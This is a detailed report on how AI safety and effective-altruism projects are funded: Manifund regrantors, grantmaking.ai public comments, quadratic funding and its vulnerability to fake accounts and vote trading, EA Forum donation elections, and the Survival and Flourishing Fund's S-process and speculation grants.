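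| Inspect Evals (tests of AI models) | 3 | $50,000 | $20,000 | October 2025 |
| Transluce (oversight of AI) | 4 | $40,000 | $10,000 | March 2026 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 3 | $28,000 | $10,000 | June 2026 |

In 22 of the 25 projects, at least two regrantors gave in the same month. They may have been copying each other, but there are other possible explanations.

The dashboard lists grants from newest to oldest, so Forethought probably received Nanda's $200,000 first and $100,000 from Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, last. Perez may have noticed Nanda's grant, but he also wrote that Forethought's work had been one of the biggest influences on his own research, which he knew independently of Nanda. Nanda had asked Forethought to apply, so the grants may have arrived together only because that was when the proposal appeared.

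The Transluce grants look more suspicious because four regrantors gave about $10,000 each, and all four had funded Forethought the month before. But $10,000 is a common amount, and 28 of the cycle's 146 grants were about that size. The four may also have agreed to share the cost. Regrantors can talk on Manifund's Discord server and at its dinners, and those conversations aren't in the public record.

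A deadline alone can produce a cluster of grants. Apart Research warned in its proposal that its funding would end in June 2025, and all four of its regrantors gave that month. Regrantors' budgets also run out or expire. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had meant to spend his budget on individual researchers who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. But in December 2025 he gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left.

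The number of regrantors who fund a project can also be a poor measure of how much they influence each other. Becker alone gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, but wrote that his opinion was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, gave $40,000 to a project on how AI systems might bargain without communicating, after several people he trusted praised the team. Two other regrantors funded the same project. If all three asked the same people, their grants could be based on one set of opinions even if none of them looked at the others' grants.

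Visible support can also make people less likely to give. Chen remembered a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought the projects were obviously good but nobody knew whose budget should pay for them. In such cases, regrantors agree more than is visible from their grants. Projects also stop attracting grants once they reach their funding goal, however many people still admire them.

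The biggest gap in the records is refusals, which do not appear on the dashboard. Nanda seemed aware of this when he funded a blogging fellowship. He wrote that the existing system had missed it, so he did not need to worry that other funders had seen it and said no.

Write-ups could be more informative with little extra effort. In its write-up form, Manifund has asked regrantors for the main reasons for a grant, their reservations, how they decided on the amount, and any conflicts of interest. One regrantor used the form to mention a recommendation from a trusted contact and to ask other funders to top up the grant. If Manifund also asked whose opinions or donations had influenced the decision, readers could tell which endorsements were new evidence. Exact times would also help, as would a short private verdict from each regrantor, recorded before the site showed who else had given.

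### grantmaking.ai

The first round on grantmaking.ai gave the public a more formal role. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, provided $1 million. Applicants posted their proposals publicly but could keep some sensitive details private. Three reviewers decided which proposals to fund, with help from public comments and endorsements. They promised a priority review to anyone who applied by 13 July 2026 and aimed to finish by 28 July. Brooks hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the round went well.

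The reviewers, Leech, Kidd and Abramovitch, were all already Manifund regrantors. On Manifund (2026), which handled the payments, Leech asked for critiques, tests of AI models and "weird maybe-cool ideas". Manifund told applicants that they could import an existing proposal with one click. A project that wins money on both platforms may have persuaded the same people with the same text, so donors shouldn't count the two grants as separate endorsements.

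When the builders announced the round, a reader warned that the reviewers might anchor on (be overly influenced by) the first few comments or names they recognised. The reader suggested collecting each reviewer's view privately and checking how it changed after the discussion. The builders replied that they had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round, and might do so in future.

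With only three reviewers, hiding the scores until everyone has submitted one could make a real difference. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the second and third always copy the first, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which roughly doubles the number of mistakes. Real reviewers would fall in between. The site could hide the scores without hiding any public comments, and the reviewers could still discuss their disagreements afterwards.

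The $100,000 for top commenters was a tenth of the round. It gave people a reason to do careful work that is usually unpaid, but the effect depends on what counts as a top comment, which the announcement did not define. Commenters will do best by writing what readers already believe if readers' votes decide, and they have a reason to agree with the reviewers if the reviewers decide. Scoring comments against the projects' eventual results would reward independent thinking, but the results may take years. Rewarding comments that contain a checkable fact the reviewers didn't know would be quicker.

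More comments may not solve the main problem. One of the builders told a prospective applicant that there seemed to be too much money and not enough great applicants, and Favaloro found something similar at Open Philanthropy.

### The case for and against public comments

The strongest argument for public comments is that they let funders share their research. Brooks complains that every new donor has to research the same project from scratch, because experienced grantmakers give their real opinions in private. One good comment can save dozens of people that work. In a 2024 comment on Timaeus, for example, Gleave praised the team for assembling good people and working quickly, but said that he had not examined the research in depth and did not want anyone to defer to him on it. He also disclosed two small ties to the organisation. Readers could tell from the comment which parts of his opinion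 to trust, which they could not have learned from a donation alone.

Public comments also let unknown people show they have good judgement, and Brooks hopes some commenters will become regrantors. Becker's career suggests that giving money away in public can help in a similar way. He began as a Manifund regrantor in 2023, and two years later he was working at METR on some of its most-discussed research. But a public record only helps if someone later checks its predictions. Otherwise the people who write most confidently may gain the best reputations.

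Brooks has acknowledged that poor reviews could steer money towards harmful projects, that applicants could learn to game the site, and that public criticism could hurt people. Manifund faced this last danger at its launch in 2023, when an anonymous commenter questioned why Weinberg had a $50,000 budget. Weinberg was young, worked for Manifund and was married to Chen. The commenter left out Weinberg's name so that the criticism would be harder to find with a search engine.

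Chen replied that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her, and that staff needed to make grants themselves to build a good site. He invited readers to judge her first two grants. Donors had good reason to ask the question, but a new employee had to watch strangers discuss whether she deserved her job. Many people who know of a serious weakness in a project will not want to put an applicant through similar public scrutiny, especially one they may meet at work.

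A page without criticism is therefore weak evidence that nobody has any. The problem is worse on Manifund because most of the detailed write-ups come from people who decided to give. Brooks had not settled how grantmaking.ai would handle negative comments, but was considering using an AI system to screen them or showing them only to verified funders. Showing them only to funders would probably make critics more honest, but other readers would see only the praise, and applicants might not be able to correct mistakes in the criticism.

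Applicants also lose some privacy. One early reader of Manifund thought that it should not have published a grant for medical expenses. Another pointed out that publicity is worse for applicants with unusual names, because a future employer can easily find their proposals, whereas someone named John Smith is practically anonymous. Chen replied to the first reader that almost nothing should be private in an ideal world, apart from dangerous information such as how to build a bomb, but he put the chance that Manifund would change its policy within a year at about 30%.

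Some projects cannot be public. A proposal to study how criminals might misuse an AI model could teach them how, and a political campaign might not want its opponents to read its plans. Manifund told applicants with sensitive projects to go to funders that keep proposals private. As a compromise, Epoch posted a proposal with very little information, but this gave other people almost nothing to comment on, and Richardson could not tell whether the project was likely to do harm.

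## Community votes and matched donations: what they funded

A community vote decides the grants, unlike public comments, which regrantors can ignore. The formula for counting the votes determines whether a project does better with a few devoted supporters or with many lukewarm ones.

### How quadratic funding works

Manifund's 2024 community round used a formula from *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018), which was meant to solve an old problem in funding public goods. People benefit from a public good, such as free software or published research, whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. As a result, ordinary fundraising brings in too little.

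Quadratic funding adds money from a matching pool until the project's total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100, with no match.

There is an argument for giving popular projects this bonus. When 100 people have each given $1, one of them can raise the project's total by about a dollar by adding a cent. That is worth doing for anyone who values the extra dollar of funding at more than a cent. Donors stop when the extra dollar is worth exactly one cent to each of them, and therefore $1 to all 100 together, which is what it costs. Buterin and colleagues proved that the same holds for any mix of large and small gifts, so every project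 gets the amount that is best for the group as a whole.

The proof assumes that donors know what a project is worth to them, decide alone, use one identity each, and don't care what the match costs. It also assumes that each project's value is independent of the others, and that each further dollar does less good than the one before. The last assumption fails for a research group that needs $50,000 to start and can do nothing with $5,000. For such cases, Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people withdraw their gifts if the total falls short, much as Manifund does with its funding minimums.

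The matching formula is also designed for donors who consider only their own benefit. If they already count a project's benefit to everyone else, as effective altruists try to, the formula gives the project too much money. It only adds up how much people want a project, so a hundred donors who overestimate the same research plan will attract a very large match for it.

### What a fixed pot changes

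Full matching is expensive. If ten projects each received $10 from 100 donors, the donations would total $10,000 and the matching pool would have to add $990,000. Rounds therefore usually fix the pool in advance and divide it in proportion to each project's score, which is the total it would get under the full formula. The table shows how this would work with a pool of $1,000.

| Gifts to the project | Score | Share of the $1,000 pot |
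|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $1 | 10,000 | $794 |
| 50 gifts of $1 | 2,500 | $198 |
| 1 gift of $100 | 100 | $8 |

Buterin and colleagues proposed a different way to limit the cost, in which a project gets a fraction of the full formula's total plus the remaining fraction of its ordinary donations. With the fraction set at a tenth, a project with 100 gifts of $1 would get $1,090 instead of $10,000. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) examines a version that distributes only the pool, not the gifts themselves, so a project can end up with less than its donors committed.

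When the matching pot is fixed, a match for one project reduces the matches for the others, which gives donors a reason to follow each other. A commenter on Manifund's announcement of the 2024 round gave an example with three charities and three donors, who have $1 each. The first donor supports only charity B, the second supports only C, and the third likes A and B equally. If the third donor splits the dollar between A and B, those two charities get 77% of the pot. If the whole dollar goes to B, which already has the first donor's dollar, they get 80%. The third donor therefore does better by joining an existing supporter, despite having learned nothing about B. Chen replied that this effect is small when each project gets only a small part of the pot, but one project in the round ended up getting a quarter of it.

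### Fake accounts and traded votes

The formula is easy to cheat. If someone donates $100 from one account, the project's score is 100, but if they split it into $10 donations from ten accounts, the score is (10 × √10)² = 1,000. Using many accounts to gain extra votes or matching money is called a Sybil attack.

Buterin and colleagues worked through a case in which a fraudster pretends to be 20 people under their cheaper formula, again with the fraction at a tenth. They calculated that the fraudster gets back $40 for every $20 paid in, and concluded that a fraud needs more than ten identities to make a profit. But they left out the part of the formula that passes on ordinary donations. With that included, the fraudster gets back $58 for every $20, and even two identities would make a 10% profit.

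Real people can get the same result by agreeing to fund each other's projects. Suppose ten project leaders have $100 each to give away. If they each fund only their own project, each project scores 100. If they each give $10 to each of the ten projects, every project scores 1,000, although no one outside the group has shown any interest.

Some of these deals may fail because members can gain by cheating each other. In another example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and share the proceeds, for a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly pays nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 in proceeds, so the scheme will tend to collapse if the others can't see who paid. This safeguard is weaker on a platform where every donation is public, because vote traders can easily check that their partners kept the bargain.

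### EA Community Choice

Manifund tried quadratic funding in August 2024 with $200,000 from an anonymous donor. Half was for members of the effective altruism community to give away, and half was for the match. Everyone who filled in a short form could claim $100. They could claim another $100 for each of seven things:

- pledging to give away 10% of their income
- organising an effective altruism group
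- having at least 100 karma, the points that users earn from upvotes, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site
- volunteering at certain conferences
- working full-time at an effective altruism organisation or on a grant
- having done any of these before 2022
- having had a Manifund account before that month

The page for Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 340 participants. The money went to whoever claimed it first, and one person who came too late reported that it had run out within hours.

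Manifund wanted the round to be more democratic than technocratic, but the bonuses gave insiders more influence. A person who put $800 into one project added 2.8 times as much to its sum of square roots as a newcomer who put in $100. Quadratic funding also assumes that donors stop giving when another dollar is worth more to them than to the project. That assumption failed here because donors were given the money and couldn't keep what they didn't donate, so their choices could show which projects they preferred, but not how much they valued them.

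According to the payments listed on Manifund's *EA Community Choice* account, 54 projects shared $99,230 in matching money.

| Project | Match | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure (the forum LessWrong and an event venue) | $24,628 | 25% |
| Act I (group chats between people and AI models) | $14,830 | 15% |
| Connect For Animals (a platform for ending factory farming) | $14,216 | 14% |
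| New Roots Institute (education about factory farming) | $10,071 | 10% |
| The other 50 projects | $35,485 | 36% |

Half of the projects got less than $500 each. At least 36% of the money went to animal welfare. Eleven projects were plainly about AI safety, not counting two conferences on AI and animals, and they got 19% of the match. The share rises to 44% if Lightcone is included, though its forum and venue also serve other subjects. Act I got most of the 19%, and the other ten projects shared $4,110, including $1,501 for MATS.

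Act I, an unusual winner, was an invite-only online community of roughly 20 to 30 participants, run by an organiser who uses the name ampdot. Participants watched how several AI models behaved when they talked to each other and to people. The matching formula counted donations regardless of the donors' reasons. Comments on Manifund's *Act I* page suggest that many supporters knew the project from Twitter. Several praised its entertainment value, and some left only an emoji. A few argued for its merits, including Scott Viteri, who wrote that if training data shapes an AI's character, conversations with supportive people might be a good way to develop a friendly one.

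Chen also had a lot of influence over the result, because whoever decides which projects are eligible for a community vote holds much of the power. He first removed Act I from the round because he doubted that it was a community project, then readmitted it when ampdot pointed out that it was about the size of a small AI safety hackathon. That decision moved 15% of the match.

Public scrutiny led to one correction in the Act I proposal, after someone at MATS noticed that it overstated ampdot's involvement in the programme. When this was pointed out, ampdot fixed the wording and apologised. Chen reported at the time of the round that outsiders' concerns had led Manifund to pause two of its roughly 160 grants.

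### How participants chose

One participant went through the whole list with his partner over three evenings. They judged each project separately before comparing notes, and were surprised by how often they disagreed. He found the animal welfare proposals better constructed than the AI ones, with stronger track records. One of his explanations was that the better AI projects already had plenty of money. If so, the low match for MATS may reflect donors' views of its funding needs rather than the quality of its work.

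The couple spread their $600 widely, partly because of the match and partly because they thought a visible sign of support was worth more to a project than another $10. Another donor admitted being more influenced by affirmation and encouragement than expected, and sometimes gave just to make sure a volunteer project got something. These are decent reasons to give $50, but they mean a long list of small donors can be a sign of goodwill and give a larger funder little evidence of quality.

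Manifund let people donate to their own projects if they disclosed it in a comment. The couple disliked this and thought it lost the information donations provide. From what they saw, most participants with their own project gave it nothing, and a handful gave it everything. Manifund's *Oliver Habryka* page lists gifts of $750 to Lightcone, which Habryka runs, and $50 to a forecasting project. The two gifts total $800, the round's maximum, so they were probably made in that round.

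When readers of the announcement asked about collusion, Chen said that he generally trusted the community, that the sums were small, and that nobody could withdraw the money into their own pocket. However, a project can pay its organiser's wages, so an organiser could still profit. Manifund relied mostly on what people reported about themselves, watched for suspicious sign-ups, and reserved the right to change the rules. For future rounds, Chen suggested making people donate $10 of their own first, and taking it from anyone who lied. This would deter fraud only if Manifund caught most of the liars, since $10 would otherwise buy control of $100 or more.

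The rules on vote trading were less clear. One commenter thought most people would see nothing wrong with "vote for my project and I'll vote for yours", and asked Manifund to state its norms. Another had assumed these trades were basically fine, at least between people who cared somewhat about each other's charities.

Chen acknowledged that collusion and usability were problems, and said he had chosen quadratic funding partly as a "rallying flag" for people interested in unusual funding mechanisms. In a Manifund newsletter after the round, *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*, he described a write-up of the results as "to come, someday" and mentioned that the investor Marc Andreessen had given $32,000 to one of the projects. People could add their own money to the round and have it matched. The formula reduces the influence of wealth, but if Andreessen's gift counted, it had the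 same weight as 18 people giving $100 each.

### The EA Forum's donation elections

The EA Forum held an election each winter from 2023 to 2025. Donors paid into a common fund, and forum users voted on which charities should receive it. The top three charities shared the money.

| Year | Voters | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | Rethink Priorities, Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for new charities, Animal Welfare Fund |
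| 2024 | 485 | Rethink Priorities, Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project |
| 2025 | 314 | Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project, Against Malaria Foundation |

The sums were small. The 2023 winners shared $34,856, and the 2025 winners shared about $15,200. The 2025 total was slightly less than the average grant by a Manifund regrantor.

None of the nine prizes went to an organisation devoted to AI safety, but two came close. In 2023, each voter divided points among the candidates. The organisers removed the candidate with the fewest points, scaled up each voter's remaining points, and repeated this until three candidates were left. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety work, began in second place with 10% of the points but was the last candidate eliminated. Only 28% of voters had given it any points, compared with 33% and 37% for the two winners that overtook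 it, so it gained less as other candidates were removed.

The forum switched to ranked-choice voting in 2024. Voters rank as many candidates as they like (*Donation Election 2025*, 2025). The organisers count everyone's first choice, eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, and pass those votes to each voter's next choice. They repeat this until three candidates remain, then divide the money among them in proportion to their final votes.

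A rule that redistributes votes favours charities that many people find acceptable, which makes it a poor fit for hits-based giving. In 2024, the rule worked against PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI US was the first choice of 43 voters, more than Rethink Priorities (32) or the Shrimp Welfare Project (36). But only 166 people ranked it, while about 250 ranked each of the winners. Of the 44 voters who ranked every charity, ten put PauseAI US last, more than put any other charity last. A single regrantor who believed in it could have funded it.

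One reader had a different objection to ranked-choice counting. Each round counts only the top remaining name on each ballot, so a charity that everybody ranks second is eliminated immediately. Counting every preference in 2024 would have produced the same three winners in a different order, with different shares of the money. The organisers kept ranked-choice voting for 2025.

Many ballots also had no effect on the final split. In 2024, about a quarter of voters ranked none of the three winners. Another reader suspected that people voted once and never came back to choose among the candidates that still had a chance.

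Forum users could see the running count in 2025, but only after 100 people had voted. The first 100 therefore voted without seeing it, which is close to Banerjee's remedy for herding. The organisers also kept the exact closing time secret to discourage tactical voters from waiting until the last minute. They allowed tactical voting, but banned voting from more than one account and accepted only accounts at least a month old. They watched for large groups of people voting for their own employers, although individuals could openly vote for theirs. In the *Donation election discussion thread*, an employee of Animal Charity Evaluators said they had ranked it first.

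Discussion seems to have had a modest effect on votes. In 2023, 32% of voters said the forum's giving season had changed their priorities, but only 5% said it had changed them noticeably or totally.

Voters were comparing shrimp, malaria and human extinction, so the results mostly reflect their views about causes rather than their judgments of AI safety organisations. Several people who worked on one problem voted for another, some because they thought their own field needed workers more than money. One voter who worked on AI risk chose only animal charities. A funder trying to find the best AI safety project would learn more from a vote limited to such projects.

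### Do forum upvotes move money?

Readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong also vote on posts and comments every day. Both sites give more weight to votes from users with more karma, and let users cast a strong vote on things they particularly like or dislike. Posts with high scores stay prominent for longer, so a few early votes can bring a post more readers, some of whom will also vote. Researchers have planted upvotes on other sites to measure this effect.

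In LessWrong's Annual Review, users return to the previous year's posts, write reviews and vote a second time. The Review uses quadratic voting, a relative of quadratic funding. Votes for a post use up a voter's budget in proportion to the square of their number, so three votes for one post use as much as single votes for nine different posts. Chen cited the Review as an example of a quadratic system that produces pretty good results.

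By then, readers know which ideas other people went on to use, so the Review is a better guide to a post's value than its score in the first week. But the Review isn't an independent check on that score, because the first score is still on the page, many of the voters are the same people, and users are unlikely to nominate a post they never saw. Agreement between the two votes may only mean that early popularity lasted. A post that did badly at first and well in the Review is more informative, because it shows what the first voters missed.

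Upvotes sometimes affect funding indirectly. In EA Community Choice, 100 karma was worth another $100 to give away. A prominent post can also reach a funder, as happened when an Open Philanthropy employee found Leech's proposal through the forum. The EA Forum's organisers try to make this happen. In *Giving season 2025 announcement* (2025), they invited charities to post about their funding gaps during a week in November, and hoped to advertise the posts to a broader audience of donors. A forum could test whether prominence brings in money by randomly selecting some of these requests to display more prominently and comparing how much they raised with the rest.

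### Evidence from cryptocurrency rounds

Cryptocurrency platforms have used quadratic funding on a larger scale, with more anonymous donors and so more opportunity for fraud. The best known is Gitcoin, which mainly funds open-source software. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, analysed its donation records and found that the matching money ran out early in each round. Donors tended to give small amounts to many projects, which used it up faster. Donations were similarly small and spread across projects in a later round on another platform, Giveth. According to Giveth's *GIV-a-Palooza Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024), 494 people made 2,393 donations worth $26,826, or about $11 per donation, which determined how a $25,000 match was split among the projects.

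Pasquini also found a significant amount of reciprocal backing, in which the people behind two projects fund each other. This could be vote trading, or it could be two programmers supporting each other because they use each other's software. It's impossible to tell which from donation records alone.

Buterin and colleagues considered fraud more devastating than collusion, but collusion harder to solve. Against fraud, they recommended checking donors' identities, auditing small groups that attract large matches, and setting fines much larger than the gains. Gitcoin has used a scoring system in which donors link accounts from other services to show that they are real people. This makes fake identities harder to create, but it can't stop real people from colluding.

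Chen mentioned a proposal by Buterin to address collusion by limiting the match that any two donors can generate together. Under the ordinary formula, the match is a sum over pairs of donors. A hundred people who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, which makes the $9,900. In Buterin's version, a pair adds less to each project's match the more projects the two have both funded. Suppose two people each give $1 to the same ten projects. They would generate $20 in matching funds under the ordinary formula. If the limit is set so that this overlap halves the amount, they generate $10, and their total could never exceed $20 however many projects they both funded.

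The limit applies to each pair, so it doesn't replace identity checks. A fraudster with ten accounts has 45 pairs, and could still generate up to $900. The limit can also penalise honest donors. Many people in a field as small as AI safety know each other, read the same forums and admire the same few organisations, so their donations will overlap whether or not they coordinate. Buterin and colleagues noticed a similar paradox in their own design, since quadratic funding is supposed to build communities but is safest among people without strong ties to each other.

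Gitcoin's *Case studies* describes a round that replaced quadratic funding with conviction voting to divide $30,000 among 21 communities. In conviction voting, support gains weight the longer a voter leaves it in place, so a last-minute surge of new accounts would achieve little, though friends who agreed to support each other from the first day would still do well.

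## Expert panels whose estimates set the grants

Votes show which projects people prefer, but on most ballots voters aren't asked how much money each project could use well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a small panel that question and uses the answers to set grants. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF calls its method the S-process, after the simulation software at its centre. SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* credits Tallinn, Oliver Habryka, Andrew Critch and two others with developing it. In each round, the funders choose four to twelve evaluators, known as recommenders.

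### How the S-process works

Recommenders draw a curve for every project they might fund, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. In a 2021 round, they drew each curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between. They then meet several times, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these determine how much money each recommender directs.

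The software then lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, it gives a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) from one recommender's share to whichever project that recommender values most, given what the project has already received. The funder can still change the result.

Suppose Maria and Ken each direct $60,000 and are considering three projects. The value of a dollar falls in a straight line from the figure shown to zero.

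| Project | First dollar, according to Maria | First dollar, according to Ken | Useless beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 10 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Training course | 6 | 6 | $120,000 |
| Newsletter | 0 | 10 | $100,000 |

Maria starts with the research project. Once it has $40,000, she thinks another dollar there is worth 6, the same as the first dollar for the course, so she begins to fund both. Ken does the same with the newsletter and the course. The alternative is to average their curves and use the averages to divide the whole $120,000.

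| Project | S-process | Averaged curves |
|---|---|---|
| Research project | $50,000 | $33,300 |
| Training course | $20,000 | $53,300 |
| Newsletter | $50,000 | $33,300 |

Averaging favours the course because its first dollar scores 6, compared with 5 for each of the other two projects. The S-process never compares Maria's numbers with Ken's, so the grants would stay the same if Ken multiplied all of his by a hundred. A project's funding depends on how high it ranks on somebody's list, and Ken's zero does not count against Maria's favourite. A project that everyone mildly likes gets money only after the favourites have received most of what they need.

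This suits hits-based giving. PauseAI US, which had many first-choice votes in the EA Forum's election but limited support beyond them, would probably do better under the S-process. But one mistaken enthusiast can also fund a harmful project, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) acknowledges that its recommendations don't represent the group's average opinion, and puts an asterisk next to any grant that a recommender wants to disown publicly. In 2025, at least two recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, but it stayed on the list.

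Recommenders can also gain by hiding what they like. If Ken realises that Maria will support the course anyway, he can enter zero for it and put all $60,000 into the newsletter. Maria then gives the course about $13,000. By Ken's real estimates, the $120,000 now does 2% more good than before, but by Maria's it does 11% less. The main protection is that other people can see the numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and has been an SFF recommender four times, argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that nobody can game the system much without it being obvious.

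Unlike a list of funded and rejected applicants, the curves also show where more money should go. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated how it would have distributed another $5 million or $15 million, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR would have received $220,000 of the extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of the extra $15 million.

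### What SFF's panels have funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave away about $2 million in its first S-process round, in late 2019. Its main 2024 round came to $19.9 million, and *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* reports a separate round that year of $4.1 million for safeguards built into hardware. The 2025 round recommended $34.3 million, about 86% of it for AI work, or between 82% and 89% depending on how one counts organisations that work in several areas. By a rougher count, AI's share of the main 2024 round was about four-fifths.

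For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20–40 million, with announcements due throughout the autumn. It set aside 30% of this for rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so AI's share may fall. These plans are a rough guide, since the 2024 and 2025 rounds both exceeded SFF's estimates.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had three groups of recommenders, called tracks, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Freedom Track was meant to focus on preventing concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track on using AI to help disadvantaged people, but members of any track could fund any eligible project.

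| Track | Recommenders | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12M | $15.0M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4M | $14.0M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4M | $1.8M |
| Simulated average | none | no figure | $3.6M |

The three recommenders in the Freedom Track directed almost as much money as the six in the Main Track, and nearly eight times as much as the three in the Fairness Track. SFF doesn't explain the difference, but Tallinn decides how much to rely on each recommender, so his opinion of them probably matters a great deal. A few of the twelve recommenders can therefore have much more influence over the grants than the rest.

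The last row is a partial test of averaging. Since 2024, SFF has included a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's. In 2025, it directed $676,000 to the research group FAR AI, which got only $243,000 from the human recommenders. It seems that many people liked FAR AI but few put it first. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated recommender. This may be because MIRI already had enough money, so it doesn't show that the average opinion of MIRI was low. Of the 88 projects on the list, 30 got all of their money from a single track.

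### A recommender's account

Mowshowitz wrote at length about his first round, in 2021, when six recommenders allocated $9.6 million. He praised the other recommenders for taking the job seriously and cooperating rather than acting strategically. He thought drawing curves forced people to be concrete, and that the software helped them find disagreements worth discussing.

But he also thought that the process rewarded applicants for presenting themselves well. He said organisations would get more money if they asked for a lot, fit a familiar kind of project, told a simple story about their impact, got to know insiders, and avoided anything that might make people uncomfortable. He made clear that he did not want them to behave this way. Vague claims about gaining influence seemed to count as a familiar story.

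The advice to ask for a lot follows from the shape of the curves. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to each of two organisations at 10, and a dollar spent elsewhere at 5. Suppose also that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the recommender thinks the organisation can use. An organisation that can use $100,000 then gets $50,000, while one that has persuaded the recommender it can use $1 million gets $500,000. Recommenders could bend the curves to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't do so enough.

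Presentation mattered especially because the panel had more money than it knew how to use. Mowshowitz believed any one of the six recommenders, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each funded things the others would have left out. Most applicants therefore only had to convince one recommender that funding them was better than leaving the money unspent. By 2026 this had changed, and Mowshowitz would happily have given away far more than the round had. Applicants now have to compete with each other, which should make the recommenders' rankings matter more.

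Recommenders had little time in both rounds. In 2021, Mowshowitz saw six- and seven-figure grants go through with remarkably little investigation, and recommenders relied on old impressions and the results of earlier rounds. He called some of this an information cascade. In 2026, SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on a round with over 200 applications, which is less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more, sometimes several times as much, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though he remains positive about it overall.

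This is the view of one participant, Mowshowitz, who disagreed with much of the effective altruist thinking he saw on the panel. But comparing the recommenders' first and final estimates could show how far they deferred to each other, since they make the first ones before the discussions and SFF lets them publish both.

### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes six to eight months. For projects that can't wait that long, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives individual budgets to about 40 "speculators", each of whom can approve a grant alone in as little as a week. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* puts their combined budget at about $20 million.

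The next panel considers the same project. If a speculator has given the project $50,000 and the panel recommends $80,000, the project gets another $30,000. If the panel recommends only $20,000, the project keeps the $50,000.

The panel's opinion also changes the speculator's budget. SFF gives the example of Alice, who starts with $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. The software compares each of those dollars with the most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round. If the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent at that best rate, its score is 33,000. Tallinn then decides how much to add to the speculators' budgets in total, and SFF divides this in proportion to their scores. If that comes to $3 per point, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 for future grants. At this rate, her budget grows whenever the panel thinks her grant was more than a third as valuable per dollar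 as the best one.

Alice therefore has a reason to find good projects early, and a run of bad choices will shrink her influence. Few other funders adjust their evaluators' budgets so systematically. But the panel usually judges the grant within months, long before anyone knows how the project turned out, so she is rewarded for agreeing with other people's forecasts. SFF says that speculators can best increase their budgets by making grants the next panel will value highly, though they are free to ignore this.

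Predicting the panel and judging projects well are the same skill only if the panel is right. They differ when a project is good for reasons the panel doesn't appreciate, which is when an independent funder would be most useful. Speculators may also know the panel's tastes very well, since five of the nine publicly named recommenders in 2025 were also on SFF's public list of speculators. When SFF scores a speculator's grant, it removes her own estimates but not those of colleagues who think as she does.

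The training programme MATS shows how the two can differ. In 2023, speculators gave it $885,000. SFF's panel and a parallel panel, Lightspeed Grants, later recommended about $346,000 between them. If the speculators had cared only about their budgets, they should have given less, yet MATS became one of the field's main training programmes. The panels may have liked MATS and thought it could raise money elsewhere, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but it does show why a panel's verdict is a poor substitute for results.

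The scoring may also encourage recommenders to gamble. In Mowshowitz's first round, they couldn't enter negative values, so a harmful grant scored zero, the same as a useless one. He suggested allowing negative values. Without them, a $50,000 grant equally likely to match the best in the round or do serious harm would return $75,000 on average in Alice's round. That is less than the $99,000 returned by the safe grant in SFF's example, but more than the $50,000 that a safe grant judged a third as valuable as the best would return.

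Speculators also largely decide which projects the panel sees. Over 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had a speculation grant, although a recommender can add others. An unusual project needs support from only one of the 40 speculators to reach the panel, but the panel will probably never consider a project that none of them supports. SFF's published results list only projects that the panel recommended, so outsiders can't see how often the panel gave nothing to a project that speculators had backed. In 2025, speculators gave seven of the listed projects a total of $590,000 more than the panel thought those projects should get.

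### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opens the S-process to any funder who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them and decide when each has received enough money. Funders can rank projects themselves or rank the evaluators, for instance by following one evaluator's recommendations until the next one looks no better than another evaluator's. On top of their grants, funders pay a fee of 5% of the amount granted, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow.

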